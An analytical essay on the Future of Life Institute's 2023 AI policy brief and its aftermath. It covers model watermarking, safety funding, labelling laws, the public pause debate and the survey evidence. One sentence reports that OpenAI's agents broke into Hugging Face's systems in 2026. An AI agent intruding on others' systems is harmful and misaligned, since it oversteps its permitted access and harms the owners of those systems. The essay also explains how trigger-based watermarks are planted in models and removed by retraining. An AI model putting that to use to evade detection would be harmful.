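In early March 2023 somebody leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved users. Anybody could then copy it. When FLI published its brief in April, Meta still did not know who had leaked the model. FLI's fifth recommendation was for governments to require developers to watermark their models.

*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) explains in more detail the two kinds of mark that FLI described. A developer can hide a string of bits in the model's parameters and read it back later, but this requires access to the parameters of the suspected copy. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to give strange answers to a secret set of inputs. For example, an image classifier could be trained to label 100 patterns of random dots as giraffes. If a rival's model also labels nearly all of them as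 giraffes, it is probably a copy. This test works even when the developer can only send inputs to the rival's model and read its answers.

FLI wrote that watermarking "provides effective protection against stealing", but Boenisch, whose review FLI cited, wrote that a watermark "does not prevent theft" and can only help the owner recognise a stolen copy. A watermark also does not let the owner withdraw a stolen copy. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model on a private computer indefinitely, and suing the leaker does not delete the copies that other people have made.

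If every copy of a model has the same mark, the owner also cannot tell which recipient leaked it, as Boenisch pointed out. Everybody already knew that the leaked model was LLaMA, but Meta needed to know who had leaked it. To trace the leak, Meta would have had to give each recipient a copy with a different mark. FLI did not ask for this, so a developer could follow its recommendation and still be as unable to trace a leak as Meta was. Even a unique mark shows only whose copy leaked, and that person may have been hacked.

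Thieves can also try to remove or forge a mark. One method is to train a new model on the marked model's answers to many questions, since the new model may not carry the mark. Boenisch's review covered only networks that sort things into categories, so it was limited evidence for language models like LLaMA. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025), researchers were still studying how long marks based on secret inputs last. Further training threatens these marks because it changes the parameters that hold them. A watermark is therefore useful evidence mainly against leakers who lack the skill to remove it.

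### Public money for safety research

FLI began its sixth recommendation by comparing the nearly $100 billion that private investors put into AI in 2022 with the estimated 100 researchers worldwide who worked full-time on making AI safe. In a footnote, FLI conceded that 100 was probably a lower bound. A much higher figure from another source counted everybody at organisations that did some safety work, including people who did none themselves.

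The comparison is between a number of researchers and an amount of money, but the conclusion holds when both are measured in dollars. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, 100 of them cost $30 million, or 0.03% of the investment. Even if the true number of researchers was ten times higher, the share would be only 0.3%.

FLI asked for more public money in three fields:

- **Alignment:** getting AI systems to act in line with their makers' intentions and values.
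- **Robustness and assurance:** making systems reliable in unexpected situations, and letting operators check that they are.
- **Explainability and interpretability:** finding out how a system reaches its answers.

There is a good economic argument for publicly funding safety research. It is a public good, since every developer can use the results, whoever paid for them. Weil thought companies would therefore do too little of it even under strict liability, and suggested prizes and subsidies. But customers want reliable systems, so some of the public money would pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

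FLI proposed that if governments built national AI laboratories, at least 25% of the resources should go to technical safety projects. This was its only figure for safety funding. It never named a sum, so the amount would depend on whether governments built such laboratories and how large they were. Public funding for this work has remained small compared with private investment in AI. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with some private backers. That is roughly $20 million, or 0.02% of what private investors put into AI in 2022.

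### Labels and loyalty

The seventh recommendation covers several kinds of deception. For fake pictures and recordings, FLI wanted research and standards on content provenance, so that a "reasonable person" could tell whether AI had made or altered something. The standards would also have to protect the creator's privacy. Identifying AI content this way is difficult because people can strip labels from files and genuine photographs often have none, so a missing label proves very little.

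FLI also wanted more laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It cited a draft article of the EU's AI Act and a 2019 California law. The California law was a weak precedent, since it covers only bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote.

The EU and California have since gone further. The AI Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not change it, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The same article of the Act requires developers to mark synthetic content in a form that computers can detect. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. A later amendment also set its start date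 at 2 August 2026.

Neither law imposes the duty of loyalty that FLI wanted for AI systems. FLI noted that laws on labelling sponsored content might not cover a disloyal chatbot's recommendations, because it is hard to trace why a model gave a particular answer. At a minimum, it wanted users to see a clear warning about any conflict of interest alongside the affected answer. Ideally, it wanted the law to require AI systems to put the user's best interests first. FLI did not discuss users whose interests conflict with other people's safety.

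The strictest rule concerns fiduciaries, such as lawyers and financial advisers, who must by law act loyally and carefully for their clients. A fiduciary who used AI would be responsible for any breach unless they could show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the AI would be as loyal and careful as a human. The pause letter used the same standard. Probably no adviser could meet it, so in practice advisers would be responsible for their AI's mistakes. FLI did not say who would be responsible if an adviser met the standard and the AI still acted against the client's interests.

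## The public defence of the demands and the six-month retrospective

FLI published its brief during a debate over whether anyone should slow AI down at all. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre did most of the public arguing for FLI, and they spent far more time on that question than on audits or liability.

### What the letter was for

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute wrote that its "central hope" was that the competing AI companies would pause and agree on a safer way to proceed. Six months later, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim had been to make it respectable to voice a common worry that people kept quiet about for fear of looking like scaremongers. By that measure, he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter".

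The two statements are compatible, since people can hope for things they do not expect. But Tegmark judged the letter by its easier aim after the harder one had failed.

Interviews from spring 2023 suggest that many early signatories shared his low expectations. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the two researchers were students. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and they spoke to 21 signatories in person. They admitted that the sample was very small and biased, so it is weak evidence about the 30,000 people who eventually signed.

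Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Signatories wanted to get the public's attention, hurry regulators along and give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Most worried less about extinction than about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

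None of these signatories would have left AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop and asked only that outsiders be able to scrutinise how companies train their models. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4. The signatures were therefore good evidence that signatories were uneasy about the speed of development, but not that they supported FLI's seven policies.

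### "No player can pause alone"

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence to an approaching asteroid and answered the usual reasons for ignoring it. One was that developers had already taken the necessary precautions. Tegmark replied that they had broken four obvious rules by teaching powerful AI to code, connecting it to the internet, letting outside programmers build on it and starting an arms race. He thought the companies' leaders meant well, but wrote that "no player can pause alone" because competition made it hard for them to stop.

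FLI's remedy, a shared commitment to pause, works only if each laboratory would prefer to stop as long as the others did. But in September Tegmark told Albergotti that many developers expected to gain enough power from advanced AI to stop everybody behind them. A developer with that plan would have a strong reason to break its promise, because it would benefit most by continuing while its rivals paused. If Tegmark was right, a voluntary pause was unlikely to work and governments would have had to enforce one.

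### Extinction and present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The pause letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they blamed present harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

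Mitchell also said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She thought the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

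FLI denied in the FAQ that it was unconcerned about present harms, citing its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Tegmark argued in TIME that problems such as bias and job losses would stop mattering if everybody died. He compared refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from those problems to refusing to discuss an asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

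The asteroid comparison shows that both problems can deserve attention, but not how legislators should divide their limited time, which depends partly on how likely extinction is. The charge of hype has become less convincing. The critics dismissed powerful digital minds as "imagined", but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist when she criticised the letter. The break-in supports the critics' point about responsibility, because a company built and ran those agents.

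Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI developer Inflection AI, accused FLI of "virtue signaling", as if only the letter's authors cared about humanity, and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. Hoffman had a commercial interest in avoiding a pause, but his point about persuasion is reasonable. It matters more for a voluntary pause than for legislation, which does not need developers' consent.

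### China and earlier technologies

Tegmark wrote in TIME that "But China!" was the loudest objection he heard. He answered that nobody would win a race to build something uncontrollable. In September he added that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than America had, because the Communist Party feared that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He argued that every government had a similar reason to restrain its own companies, and that governments could then negotiate as the United States and the Soviet Union had. Aguirre told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow down releases.

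This is a good reply to people who assume China would never regulate its companies. But a government that fears losing power to a company could instead take over the company's project and continue it. Tegmark's argument works only if governments believe they could not control a superintelligence themselves. China's approval process is weak evidence of that belief, since a country can restrict chatbots while training more powerful models.

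FLI also had to answer the claim that nobody can stop a technology. In the FAQ it cited the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, while Tegmark preferred the example of how new medicines are approved. Aguirre added human cloning, biological weapons and Cold War nuclear treaties in *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, published in The Hill. These precedents show that societies can restrain useful or profitable technologies. They are less helpful on how to restrain AI in practice, because a general-purpose system, unlike a medicine, has no fixed use to test it for.

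### The demands after six months

The Future of Life Institute's retrospective, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), listed four achievements, none of which was a new law: a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, made that point in a statement that FLI published alongside its own. He wrote that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and that "No new laws have passed." He also complained that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data. Marcus was right about the lack of new laws in Europe and the United States, but he overlooked the rules China already had for chatbots.

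FLI issued seven questions for companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Answers Now* (2023):

1. Could your systems destroy civilisation?
2. Do you understand how they work?
3. What would make you pause, and how would you do it?
4. Could people use your systems to kill and hurt others?
5. Are you responsible for the harm they cause?
6. Could humanity lose control of them, and what is your plan for preventing this?
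7. Is such powerful AI compatible with democracy?

The third question is the most useful, because a precise answer would let outsiders check whether a company kept its word. FLI also asked what would stop a company from moving its threshold as it got closer to reaching it. The seventh question is closer to an accusation, since FLI asked whether companies would destabilise democracies by giving individuals "such terrifying power".

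In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered the sixth question when he said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute linked to the April brief for its policy recommendations but summarised them quite differently. Aguirre's article in The Hill changed the list again.

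| Subject | Brief, April | Retrospective, September | Aguirre in The Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Risk assessment before access | Registration of large computing resources | Federal registry of giant AI experiments; safety and verification features in chips |
| Release | Certificate from an accredited auditor | Audits, and a licence if the developer proves the system safe, secure and ethical | Proof of safety before deployment |
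| Power to halt development | Not explicit | Leaders need the technical and legal capability | Government must be able to trigger a pause |
| Liability | Strict for some developers | Not in the summary | Developers liable for harm |
| Leaks, research funding and labels | One recommendation for each | Not in the summary | Not mentioned |

FLI asked for less on compute in the September summary than in the brief, because registration shows a government who has the chips but doesn't require anyone to assess the risks before using them. It asked for more on release, because the brief would have let a developer disclose some remaining risks and proceed. FLI did not explain either change. It introduced the summary with "They include", so it had not formally abandoned the other recommendations, and it kept liability as the fifth question. But it left out labels for synthetic content, the recommendation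 that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had singled out for agreement.

Aguirre's most important addition was the government's ability to trigger a pause, which addressed the original letter's lack of any means to enforce its moratorium. "The brake pedal does not even exist," he wrote. A registry would have been useful whether or not a pause followed. President Biden's October 2023 order created something similar, but President Trump later revoked the order. Aguirre did not say what should trigger a pause, although FLI was asking companies the same question.

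### The evidence from surveys

Tegmark opened his TIME essay with the claim that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The claim comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. It assigned questions at random, so only some respondents answered each one. It ran a larger survey in 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

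| Cause of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 2022 median (answers) | 2023 median (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) |

FLI's claim is therefore based on 162 answers to the question about control. FLI's list of questions for companies included a fairly accurate version of that result. Tegmark's version left out the loss of control and the alternative outcome of permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. The median answer to the question closest to his wording was 5%.

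The 2022 answers are also inconsistent, because respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, which includes it. AI Impacts suggested that random differences between the two groups of respondents might explain this, or that the more specific story might have seemed more plausible.

The 2023 survey produced the same medians from a much larger sample. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778 (15%) took part. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. "Nearly half" would have been a fair summary of most of these results.

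Mitchell suspected that junior researchers, and people keen to have their voices heard, were more likely to respond. She had ignored her invitation to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's leader answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as the rest. It is therefore unlikely that the result arose because worried researchers were more likely to respond.

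The greater weakness is that nobody knows how to calculate these probabilities. The 2023 survey paper cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked the question. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from observations, but the AI researchers were guessing. Their answers are good evidence that many of them took extinction seriously, but poor evidence of how likely it is.

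Despite their concern, most respondents did not favour a slowdown either. When asked in 2023 which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% chose a faster one. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. FLI had just left public funding for that research out of its September summary.

The polling evidence was weaker still. FLI reported that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause and that 4% "strongly" opposed it, which compares all the supporters with only the firmest opponents. Other figures came from the AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for AI regulation. FLI gave no source for four of the twelve entries on its list.

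### How much the letter changed

FLI claimed that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", but a Monmouth University poll it cited shows that public worry was already widespread. In the poll, 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat, and 55% favoured a federal agency for AI modelled on the one that approves medicines. The file FLI linked to is dated 15 February 2023, five weeks before the letter.

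The European Commission had also proposed the AI Act two years earlier. GPT-4 had impressed politicians and journalists as well as FLI, so hearings would probably have taken place without the letter. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a separate statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which may have carried more weight with governments because the developers themselves had signed it.

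There is better evidence that the letter made the subject easier to discuss. According to FLI's FAQ, UNESCO used it within days to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. Axios judged that the letter had helped normalise deep fears about AI. By September 2026 Hubinger could say publicly, while working for Anthropic, that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people still treated his remark as a gaffe or a marketing ploy, so the worry Tegmark wanted to legitimise had become common but was still not entirely respectable.

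### From a pause to a prohibition

In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) welcomed Biden's order, the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act and a declaration on AI safety that 28 countries had signed in Britain, but he wrote that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. He restated most of the original letter's policies, including the call for institutions to cope with economic disruption, which the brief had dropped. He also asked for strong cybersecurity standards, which the brief had lacked. He did not include watermarks or limits on compute.

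Aguirre also questioned whether anybody needed vastly more powerful systems. He thought narrower, controllable AI could deliver the promised benefits in medicine and science. The 2023 letter had asked developers to wait until they could build the more powerful systems safely, but Aguirre now doubted that they should build them at all. He developed this view in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argued for hard limits on computing power.

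FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and strong public support for building it. These conditions address Schuett's objection to a pause defined by its length, but FLI did not say who would decide whether they had been met. Because the ban depends on a system's abilities, it would also be harder to enforce in advance than a limit on training compute.

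FLI's work in 2026 has extended beyond the prohibition. In February, after the US Department of War gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses of its models, Tegmark called on lawmakers to write the disputed "red lines" into law. In March, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Critics had accused FLI of neglecting present harms of this kind. When world leaders at the United Nations called in September for restraint in the race to superintelligence, FLI welcomed the call but said the situation required "practical solutions", of which its 2023 brief had offered more than its 2025 statement.
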